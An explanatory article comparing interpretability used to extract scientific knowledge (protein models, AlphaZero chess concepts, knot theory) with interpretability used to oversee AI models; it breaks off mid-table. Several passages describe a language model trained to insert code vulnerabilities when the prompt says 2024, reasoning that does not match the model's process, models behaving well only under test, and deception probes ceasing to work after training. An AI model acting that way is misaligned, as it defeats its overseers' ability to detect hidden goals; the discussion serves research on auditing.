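# Extracting scientific knowledge from trained models versus understanding the models themselves

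## Two reasons to look inside a trained model

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. People use it to answer two kinds of question. A biologist working with ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences, may want to know what it has learned about proteins. An engineer about to give a chat assistant access to a company's computers may want to know whether the assistant is pursuing a hidden goal.

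The biologist is doing *knowledge extraction*, which means studying a trained model's internals to learn about the domain behind its training data, in this case biology. *InterPLM* (2024), for example, reports patterns inside ESM-2 that can fill in missing entries in protein databases, and other researchers have extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. The engineer is doing *oversight*, which means studying a model to judge its goals, reasoning and likely behaviour, and to decide whether to trust it. Some researchers practise oversight on models that colleagues have deliberately trained to have a hidden goal.

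Outputs alone do not settle either question. ESM-2 returns predictions without reasons. A chat assistant gives reasons, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which a language model's written reasoning did not fully match the process behind its answer. Testing can also miss harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would not have seen it.

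### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. The calculation runs in layers. In the simplest kind, the network multiplies a list of numbers $x$ by a table of weights $W$, adds a list of offsets $b$, and applies a simple function $\sigma$, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The result, $h = \sigma(Wx + b)$, goes to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output.

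Training sets the weights. For a protein model, developers take a protein sequence, written with one letter per amino acid, hide some of the letters, and have the network predict them. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. An algorithm compares each prediction with the true letter, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight a little in that direction. After very many repetitions, the predictions become good.

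No biologist types facts about proteins into the model. If detecting that a stretch of sequence forms a binding site (the part of a protein where another molecule attaches) helps the model predict the hidden letters, training tends to produce weights that detect binding sites. But nobody chose those weights, and nothing in the file marks which ones detect binding sites.

A chat assistant's training starts in much the same way, but the model learns from text instead of proteins and predicts the next word. Developers then train it further by rewarding the kinds of answer they want. The reward depends on the answer, so training reinforces whatever internal process produces good answers, including one the developers did not have in mind. Barez and colleagues write more generally that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

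A network can learn a surprising method even for a very easy task. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards, by analyzing the network's internal workings.

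### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

All this work uses *activations*. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. When ESM-2 processes a protein, each layer produces one such list for every amino acid in the chain. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, researchers can record every activation exactly, as often as they like. The recorded activations contain everything the layer passes on, but the numbers have no labels explaining what they mean.

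Looking at one entry of the list at a time (a "neuron") to see which inputs make it large often fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. A list of $n$ numbers allows only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, the concepts interfere with one another somewhat, but this does little harm if only a few are present at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and neurons with mixed meanings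 can arise in other ways.

Researchers therefore mostly look for *features*, which are directions or components in the activations that respond to one recognisable thing. For example, a feature might be a direction along which ESM-2's activations move whenever the input contains a binding site. A *concept vector* is a direction that someone has taken to represent a particular concept. A feature that fires on the right inputs shows that the network distinguishes those inputs from others, but not what it does with the distinction.

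If a researcher knows what she is looking for, she can train a *probe*. She collects inputs with known labels, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation alone. Probes on the model with the 2023 and 2024 behaviour detected whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing gives 50%. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the network uses it, because a probe can succeed on activity that has no causal connection to the output. Another important limit for knowledge extraction is that a probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of.

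A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that takes an activation $h$, rewrites it as a much longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from $z$. Its training minimises the average, over a great many activations, of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily they count. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one learned direction, and the SAE rebuilds the activation by adding together the few directions that are switched on, each in proportion to its entry. Those directions are the candidate features.

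The penalty uses the sum of the entries' sizes as a substitute for the number of non-zero entries, which would be more natural to penalise. That number stays the same when an entry changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. However, penalising the sum pushes every active entry towards zero, even when the feature is clearly present. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty. Its SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone.

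An SAE applied to ESM-2 produced some features that match known biological annotations and other coherent features that match none. The unmatched features are attractive to anyone hoping to find something new, but they are only candidates. Someone still has to name each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and the name can be wrong. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues discuss, annotators gave the same directions in a language model dramatically different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), reports that in several settings, SAEs trained on networks with randomised weights scored about as well on common measures of interpretability as SAEs trained on real ones. Since a random network has learned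 nothing, readable features alone are not evidence of learned knowledge.

SAEs also miss some of the information in a model's activations. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million features, the model's performance at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This is the more serious weakness for oversight. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in the SAE's dictionary has learned little, because deception may be represented in the part of the activations that the SAE missed.

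*Attribution* has the narrower goal of measuring how much each input or feature contributed to a particular output. For a network that predicts heart-disease risk from a photograph of the retina, an attribution map marks the pixels that raised the prediction, but it doesn't show how the network computed its answer from them. The map can also be misleading. Many methods rely on gradients (the rate at which the output changes as the input changes), which only approximate the true contribution. Sharkey and colleagues cite tests in which some of these methods produced maps that did not depend on the model or on the process that generated the data.

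To find out whether a network uses something, a researcher has to perform an *intervention*, which means altering or deleting an internal component and observing how the output changes. Suppose she runs a language model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an activation, then runs the model on "the capital of France is" and puts the saved activation in place of the new one. If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, that activation carries information about which country the question concerns, and the model uses that information. The experiment doesn't test whether the model uses information that both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer must be a city.

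This is the field's best evidence of use, though it is not conclusive. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the edited direction was a mixture of two parts: one that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and another that was connected to the output but normally dormant. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, and so changed the answer by a route the model does not ordinarily take. The opposite error also occurs, because deleting a component the model uses may change nothing if a backup does the same job.

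If a researcher edits one SAE feature and then puts the whole rebuilt activation back into the model, the output reflects both the edit and the SAE's reconstruction error. She can avoid this by keeping the original activation and adding only the change produced by the edit. Controls like this help researchers assess a description's *faithfulness*, meaning how well it matches what the model computes.

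### How one field came to hold both aims

Both aims are older than the current tools. Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, converted networks trained on molecular biology problems into rules that an expert could read. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave both reasons for such work. Designers and users must understand how a system reaches its decisions to be confident in it, and a system may discover relationships in the data whose importance people had not recognised.

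Their program, Trepan, queried the network without looking inside it and built a decision tree, a kind of flow chart, that imitated the answers. On a heart-disease data set, the tree classified 81.8% of test cases correctly and agreed with the network on 94.1%. The first figure matters to a cardiologist who hopes to learn something about heart disease, and the second to someone who wants to know whether the tree is a fair account of the network.

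In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) listed scientific understanding and safety as separate situations that call for explanations, along with "mismatched objectives", where a system optimises a stand-in for what people want. They argued that all three call for explanations because people cannot fully specify what they are after. For example, people cannot completely state what counts as knowledge or list every way a system might fail.

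Today's tools owe more to safety. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reconstruct a network's internal computation. According to Bereska and Gavves, it differs from the rest of the field partly in being strongly motivated by AI safety. Scientists then borrowed its methods. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) describe a growing body of work that applies SAEs and related tools to models of proteins and cells. They doubt that this work can go as far as its supporters hope because, they argue, interpretability is about "the *model*, not the *world*."

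Sharkey and colleagues, some thirty researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, include both aims in one list of goals. The list begins with monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and ends with extracting knowledge from them "so we can better model the world", which they call microscope AI. Most of their review covers methods, which they treat as common to all the goals.

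Conferences have done less to merge the two. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a workshop on discovery, *ML Interpretability for Scientific Discovery*, in 2020. ICML's 2026 *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* cites both safety and scientific understanding; its predecessor in 2025 drew more than 600 people. NeurIPS has scheduled a separate workshop on finding new knowledge in AI models, *Interpretability for Discovery*, for 13 December 2026. One of its organisers, Yonatan Belinkov, helped popularise probes.

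Been Kim, co-author of the 2017 paper, has proposed a way to tell the aims apart. According to the forum post *Is interpretability for control or for science* (2025), she pictures one space of what machines understand and another of what humans understand. Interpretability moves something from the machine's space to the human one, and its main value lies in teaching humans what only the machine understands. Bringing the machine's representations closer to human understanding is better described as controllability, and her main example is safety work. This distinction fits steering and correcting models well, but it fits oversight less well, because an auditor who discovers a hidden goal has also moved something from the machine's space to the human one. The auditor has learned a fact about the model, however, while the biologist hoped to learn one about proteins.

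## What each kind of claim needs in order to be true

Suppose a biologist finds a feature in ESM-2 that activates on known binding sites and also on part of a protein that nobody has studied. She concludes that this part is probably a binding site too. She reasons from a description ("this feature detects binding sites") to the model, and then from the model to the protein. The first step requires faithfulness, meaning that the description matches what ESM-2 computes. The second requires a *model-world link*, which is evidence that what the model has learned corresponds to the real phenomenon.

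Now suppose an auditor finds no sign of a hidden goal in a chat assistant and concludes that a company can safely give the assistant access to its computers. She also starts from a description of the model, but her conclusion is about what the model will do in untested situations. She too needs faithfulness, but she also needs *coverage*, because a goal could be in a part of the model she did not examine, and *stability*, because the model may change after she examines it or behave differently because she is examining it.

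The biologist has a big advantage over the auditor because she can take the protein to a laboratory and see whether anything binds there. The equivalent experiment for the auditor would be to deploy the assistant and see how it behaves. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) points out that any evaluation short of deployment is only a proxy for how a system will perform.

### How a wrong reading can lead to a true hypothesis

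If the laboratory test succeeds, the biologist's conclusion stands even if she was wrong about the feature. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) explains this with an old distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, where they show that it is true. A network can help with discovery without playing any part in the justification.

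One of Duede's cases comes from mathematics. Researchers suspected that the geometric properties of a knot were related to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%, so there was apparently something to find. Attribution pointed to three of the geometric quantities. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it related to the signature. They then constructed knots that broke the conjecture, repaired it, and proved that there is a constant $c$ such that every hyperbolic knot $K$ (a large class of knots) satisfies

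$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature and vol and inj are two further geometric quantities. The proof makes no use of the network. If the attribution method had picked out the right quantities by luck, the theorem would be just as true.

Duede's other case is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks will occur. The best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583, while a neural network reached 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random place that had an aftershock above a random place that did not, so guessing gives 0.5.) Without looking inside the network, the researchers compared its predictions with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede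 argues that nobody needs to know whether the network represents these quantities, because the improved theory has to be judged on its own physics and predictions.

This argument works only where there is an independent check. Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when the network's output is itself the finding, as in a medical diagnosis.

The same applies to an audit that clears a model. Suppose an auditor believes that a certain direction in the activations represents deception, but it tracks formal language. The direction stays inactive in her tests, so she approves the model, and the model happens to be honest. Her verdict is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model is honest, because she would also have approved a dishonest model that wrote casually.

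A mistaken reading of a model can still help an auditor find a problem. If it leads her to try an unusual prompt and the model reveals a password, the problem is real whatever her reason for trying the prompt. But an unfaithful method cannot justify the reassurance that a developer wants from an audit before deployment.

### What connects a model to the world

We can understand every step of a model and still not know whether it explains what happens in the world. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many cities are segregated. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. The model shows only that mild preferences *could* segregate a city. Researchers needed evidence about why real people move to say that they did, and they gathered some only many years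 later.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses this example to introduce *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target. She argues that link uncertainty, more than opacity, limits what scientists can understand with a neural network. To show this, she compares three networks that are equally opaque:

- A network that identifies melanoma from photographs has a strong link, because doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer. The link is limited mainly to white skin, which dominated the training images.
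- Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, has a weaker one. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A third network guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and photographic conventions, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

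Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, extends the comparison with Schelling and treats the networks used in science as highly idealised toy models. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, rejects that comparison, arguing that a network is grounded in real data from the start. Scientists instead face what Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty": they don't know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies the network finds.

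Jensen's diagnosis fits the dating photographs well, because the pattern was in the data and the developers were wrong about its cause. But the melanoma network shows that a pattern can also fail to hold outside the group that supplied the data. An extraction claim therefore needs evidence that the pattern holds beyond the training data and, if the claim is causal, evidence about the mechanism.

Other philosophers doubt that scientists can set opacity aside so easily. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* asks how scientists could transfer understanding from a model to its target if they do not understand the model. The answer depends partly on whether they do not understand *how* the network learns and computes or *what* it has found in the data. They can make progress on either without the other. Particle physicists, for example, can remove information about a particle's mass from their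 data and see whether a network still separates the signal from the background. If it no longer can, they have learned that it relied on mass, although they still know nothing about its inner layers. But if the network relies on something for which physicists have no concept, they do not know what to remove.

For some models, it is possible to state the link mathematically. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, do so for models that predict a quantity $Y$ from inputs $X$. They imagine a researcher, Laura, who wants to know how pupils' maths grades relate to their grades in Portuguese. She trains a network to predict the maths grade from everything she knows about each pupil. If she trains it to minimise squared error, the best possible network $m$ would output $E[Y \mid X]$, the average maths grade among pupils with attributes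 $X$. Laura is interested in only one attribute, the Portuguese grade $X_p$, so she averages the predictions over pupils who have that grade:

$$E[Y \mid X_p] = E[\,m(X) \mid X_p\,]$$

Her network is not the best possible one, which introduces *model error*. She also has a limited number of pupils to average over, which introduces *estimation error*. Freiesleben and colleagues estimate both, and find that Laura can be confident about Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but not about higher or lower grades, which few pupils received. Even a perfect estimate would describe only an association, so it would not show whether tutoring in Portuguese improves a pupil's maths.

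The equation describes the network as a whole, not single elements or SAE features. Freiesleben and colleagues call the analysis of single model elements "a hopeless enterprise". A biologist who finds an interesting feature in ESM-2 has no comparable formula linking it to biology, and has to rely on existing annotations and new experiments.

In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, Mengaldo (2024) says less formally that an account of what a model relied on should be accurate, reproducible and understandable to experts in the subject. These requirements assume that the model has learned something real. If it has learned a spurious correlation, even an accurate account can lead scientists to pursue the wrong explanation.

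### One model, two correct attributions

Freiesleben and colleagues warn researchers not to confuse auditing a model with learning from it. An auditor is sceptical of the model and has facts or standards to check it against, while a scientist trusts the model because she hopes to learn something new from it. The correct way to calculate Shapley values, for example, can depend on which of the two a researcher is doing.

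Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In attribution, the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are its output. One reveals the inputs in some order, notes how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. With $M$ inputs, the credit for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\right]$$

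where $R$ is an order, $S_R$ is the set of inputs revealed before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines two ways of defining $v$. The *interventional* version fixes the known inputs and fills in the rest as if they were unrelated to the known ones. The *observational* version fills in the rest with values that tend to accompany the known ones.

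A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. A model predicts a health risk from waist size $x_1$ alone, so $f = x_1$. Body mass index (BMI), $x_2$, is not in the model, but it has a correlation of 0.8 with waist size and therefore also carries information about the risk. Both are normally distributed and expressed in standard deviations from the average. For a person one standard deviation above average on both, the expected outputs are:

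| Known inputs | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Waist only | 1 | 1 |
| BMI only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, waist size adds 1 in either order and BMI adds nothing, so waist size gets a credit of 1 and BMI gets 0. In the observational version, waist size adds 1 and BMI adds 0 if waist size comes first. If BMI comes first, it adds 0.8 and waist size adds the remaining 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives waist size a credit of 0.6 and BMI 0.4.

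An auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses should take the interventional answer, since changing a person's BMI entry would not change the output. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about the risk should take the observational one, since the model's use of waist size instead of BMI may be an accident of training. Neither answer shows that waist size or BMI *causes* the risk.

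Chen and colleagues compared interventional and observational Shapley values on two tasks. First, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Using the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than using the observational one. They then used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of those 40 genes.

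They also recovered the genes faster by training a different kind of model, which spreads its weight over correlated inputs, and applying the interventional version to it. This worked about as well and took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation had taken six hours. A scientist can change models like this because she is interested in the genes, but an auditor has to examine the model that people will use.

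An auditor may want the observational version, though. Suppose a bank removes a sensitive attribute from its model, but another input stands in for it. The interventional version gives the removed attribute no credit, while the observational version can reveal the dependence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the distinction between true to the model and true to the data, and compares both versions on an income-prediction task.

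The observational version also has practical drawbacks. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) explains that it requires estimating how the inputs vary together, which is often difficult. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the results can be very sensitive to sparse data.

### What an auditor has to cover

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that testing alone cannot establish that a system is safe, because there are usually far too many possible inputs to try. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. An attribution map can highlight the label without explaining why CLIP relies on it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to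 both images and text, which made it easy to predict how written labels would affect it.

Kästner and Crook conclude that safety requires an account of how a system works as a whole. Their main case is InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers traced how it uses more than 50,000 parameters across five layers to detect curves. They then followed this account to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

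This is unusually good evidence of faithfulness, but it concerns one ability in the early layers of one image classifier. The argument shows what kind of evidence an auditor would want, but not that anyone can produce it for a large language model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says the field's challenges include scaling its methods to the most advanced models and finding principled ways to evaluate claims about mechanisms.

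Coverage also depends on the auditor's examples. Räuker and colleagues note that labeling neurons by the inputs that activate them is limited by the variety of the examples and the quality of their labels. If a neuron responds only to requests for bank transfers and the examples contain none, the auditor will not find out what it does.

Unlike the biologist's protein, the model an auditor studies can change soon after the study is done. A developer can retrain a chat assistant the day after an audit, and the audit then describes weights that are no longer in use. Training can also make the auditor's tools unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever a deception probe fires, the model may become honest, or its activations may shift so that the probe no longer works. And if a model can distinguish a test from real use, as the model in Barez and colleagues' experiment distinguished 2023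 from 2024, it may behave well only during the test.

### What a miss costs

Coverage matters more to the auditor because the same mistake has different consequences for her and the scientist. In a hypothetical case with 40 real items to find, a search flags 100 candidates, 20 of which are real.

If the items are unknown protein functions, the biologist tests all 100 candidates, discards 80, and makes 20 discoveries. Missing the other 20 leaves her no worse off than before. If the items are triggers that make a chat assistant behave dangerously, developers can fix the 20 that the auditor found, but the other 20 remain. Because an attacker needs only one trigger, finding half of them may reduce the danger by less than half.

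The biologist and the auditor might therefore choose different searches. Suppose a stricter search flags 10 candidates, of which 9 are real. A biologist whose laboratory tests are expensive may prefer it, since nearly every test would produce a discovery. It is much worse for the auditor because it misses 31 of the 40 triggers. If she can check candidates easily, she would prefer a search that flags 2,000 and includes all 40.

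In practice, nobody knows that the total is 40. The biologist doesn't need that number, but the auditor can't interpret her result without some idea of it. Fixing 20 triggers is an excellent result if there were no others, but an alarming one if 20 remain. This is a reason to test auditing methods on models with planted objectives, where the researchers know what there is to find.

The harm from an error depends on the claim and does not always divide neatly between science and oversight. A scientist who says that a drug has no dangerous side effects needs coverage as much as an auditor does. False alarms can also do harm in oversight, by keeping a useful model out of service or leading reviewers to ignore warnings. Sullivan argues more generally, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that a model needs more outside validation and more transparency when there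 is more *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from drawing a wrong conclusion.

### When one finding serves both aims

Some knowledge matters to both extraction and oversight, so separating the two may seem artificial. If a chat model has learned how to make a nerve agent, the people overseeing it want to find out, and they may use the same methods as a chemist trying to learn chemistry from it. Räuker and colleagues say looking inside a network is well suited to detecting hidden knowledge, which they note may contribute to deception.

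The methods overlap, but the chemist and the overseer have to establish different things. The chemist claims that a reaction works, and can run it to find out. The overseer claims that the model could help someone make a weapon. Many audits can do without a model-world link, but she needs one because a recipe that fails is less dangerous than one that works. She also needs evidence that the model would use the knowledge in an answer, which a probe alone cannot provide. To claim that the model *lacks* the knowledge, she needs coverage as well, which a successful experiment in the chemist's laboratory would not provide.

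Scientists also need to audit their models. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend several rounds of auditing and improvement before drawing scientific conclusions from a model. But these audits can be narrower than those a chat assistant needs. A researcher studying lung disease has to check that her network is not relying on the brand of scanner a hospital uses, but she does not have to predict how it would respond to a photograph of a cat.

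## Chess: concepts that players had not named

Chess removes much of the doubt about whether a model has learned something real, because the rules define the game completely, players can try any idea on a board, and results show who is stronger. Centuries of books and recorded games also provide a rough record of what people already know, which a researcher needs before claiming that a model has found something new.

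Researchers at DeepMind have looked for new ideas in their program AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to build a tree of possible continuations, following promising moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. AlphaZero plays the move ranked highest by the search, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the final results.

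### Probing for ideas that players already have

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether AlphaZero's network had learned human concepts even though it was trained without human games. They defined each concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. One function returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others measure how freely the pieces can move or how safe the king is. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written such functions by hand, and the researchers added 116 of their own.

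The researchers then took positions from 100,000 human games, recorded AlphaZero's activations at every layer, and trained linear probes to predict each concept's value. They repeated this for snapshots of the network from different stages of training. Probes did poorly on the raw input and on the untrained network, so their later success reflected something AlphaZero had learned. For many concepts, accuracy began to climb after about 32,000 of the million training steps. They also fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the number of pieces of each type on each side. The weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth far more than a knight.

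Probing cannot find an idea that players have not named, because probes need labeled positions and nobody could write the function to label them.

The results suggested that the network might use concepts that players had not named. Accuracy usually rose through the early layers and levelled off after about the tenth of 20, and for some concepts it fell again. The later layers might have been selecting a move, or computing something not on the list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues also tried splitting the activations into recurring components without labels, but could not explain most of those in the later layers. They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

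### Using the search tree in place of human labels

Five of the same researchers took up that question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). They look for *machine-unique knowledge*, which is useful knowledge that a model has and people do not. They write it as $M - H$, where $M$ is what machines know and $H$ is what humans know. Their example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, a move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

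The method gets its labels from AlphaZero's search. In any position, the search tree contains the line of play that AlphaZero chose and other lines that it rated lower. Suppose it chose a line because that line steadily increases some quality, which may be familiar, such as control of space, or may be one that nobody has named. If this quality corresponds to a direction $v$ in the network's activations, then at every step the activation in the chosen line should lie further along $v$ than the activation in a lower-rated line.

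Schut and colleagues look for the simplest $v$ that meets this condition:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the chosen line, $z_t^{-}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the worse line, and $T$ is the number of moves compared. The product $v \cdot z$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$ pushes most entries of $v$ to zero, as the same penalty does in an SAE, and so keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. If AlphaZero chose the line to *prevent* something, the inequality points the other way. (Taken literally, a $v$ made up entirely of zeros satisfies every condition, so a working version needs an extra requirement, such as a minimum gap between the two sides.)

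A single pair of lines leaves too many possibilities, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each activation has three entries:

| Step | Chosen line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 4, 2) | (3, 1, 5) |

The second entry is always higher in the chosen line, so $v = (0, 1, 0)$ works. The third entry is always lower, so $v = (0, 0, -1)$ works too. Suppose another worse line leaves the chosen one after the first move and has the activation (3, 6, 5) at step 2. Its second entry is higher than the chosen line's, which rules out $(0, 1, 0)$, but $(0, 0, -1)$ still works. For this reason, Schut and colleagues add lines that branch off at several depths. They also ignore pairs that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

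An earlier and longer version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), explains how they picked the positions. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games and kept the 3,974 positions where the final program and an earlier, slightly weaker snapshot preferred different moves. If the moves differ, the final program is probably relying on something it learned late in training, when it was already very strong, so what it learned is less likely to be basic.

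The researchers also tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On positions held back for testing, the resulting vectors satisfied about 92% of the conditions for a set of standard strategic themes and about 76% for Stockfish's measurements. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a theme made it solve more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses those directions. This intervention covered only themes with human names, so the case for the unnamed concepts depends on other evidence.

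### Two filters that few candidates survived

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues required each concept to be new and teachable.

To test teachability, they collected *prototypes*, positions in which the same $v$ separated AlphaZero's chosen line from the worse ones. Their student was the latest earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that agreed with the final program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

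A student would probably improve after studying any of AlphaZero's moves, so for comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples shown, the students that studied a concept's prototypes improved much more, even when tested on random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play.

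The novelty filter compares each vector with human and AlphaZero games. The researchers took 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and as many from AlphaZero's, ran both sets through AlphaZero's network, and used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to summarise each set of activations as a list of perpendicular directions. They then tried to rebuild $v$ from the first $k$ directions in each list. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

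$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

The $u_i$ are the directions, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the weights that give the best fit. A positive score means AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested.

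The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000. This filtering can discard good concepts along with bad ones, which would matter to someone auditing the model but not to a chess player.

Both versions of the study attribute the 97.6% figure to the rule for choosing a student. Some of the concepts in that 97.6% may have failed without a student trying to learn them, because every available snapshot already played most of the prototypes correctly. The figure therefore does not show that 97.6% of the concepts the method finds in AlphaZero are unteachable.

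The novelty score is also limited because it measures what turns up in human games, not what players understand. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. The broader evidence that machine-unique knowledge exists has the same limitation, since it also relies on comparing games. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games produced activations that vary in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. The raw positions were about equally varied (728 directions against 730), so the difference arises inside the network. But an extra direction need not be a useful idea. It would be better evidence of novelty if very strong players missed the idea when they needed it.

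### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

The researchers recruited Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each worked at home on a different set of three or four concepts.

In the first phase, the grandmasters had two hours to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the second phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments gave the wrong reason for it.

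| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
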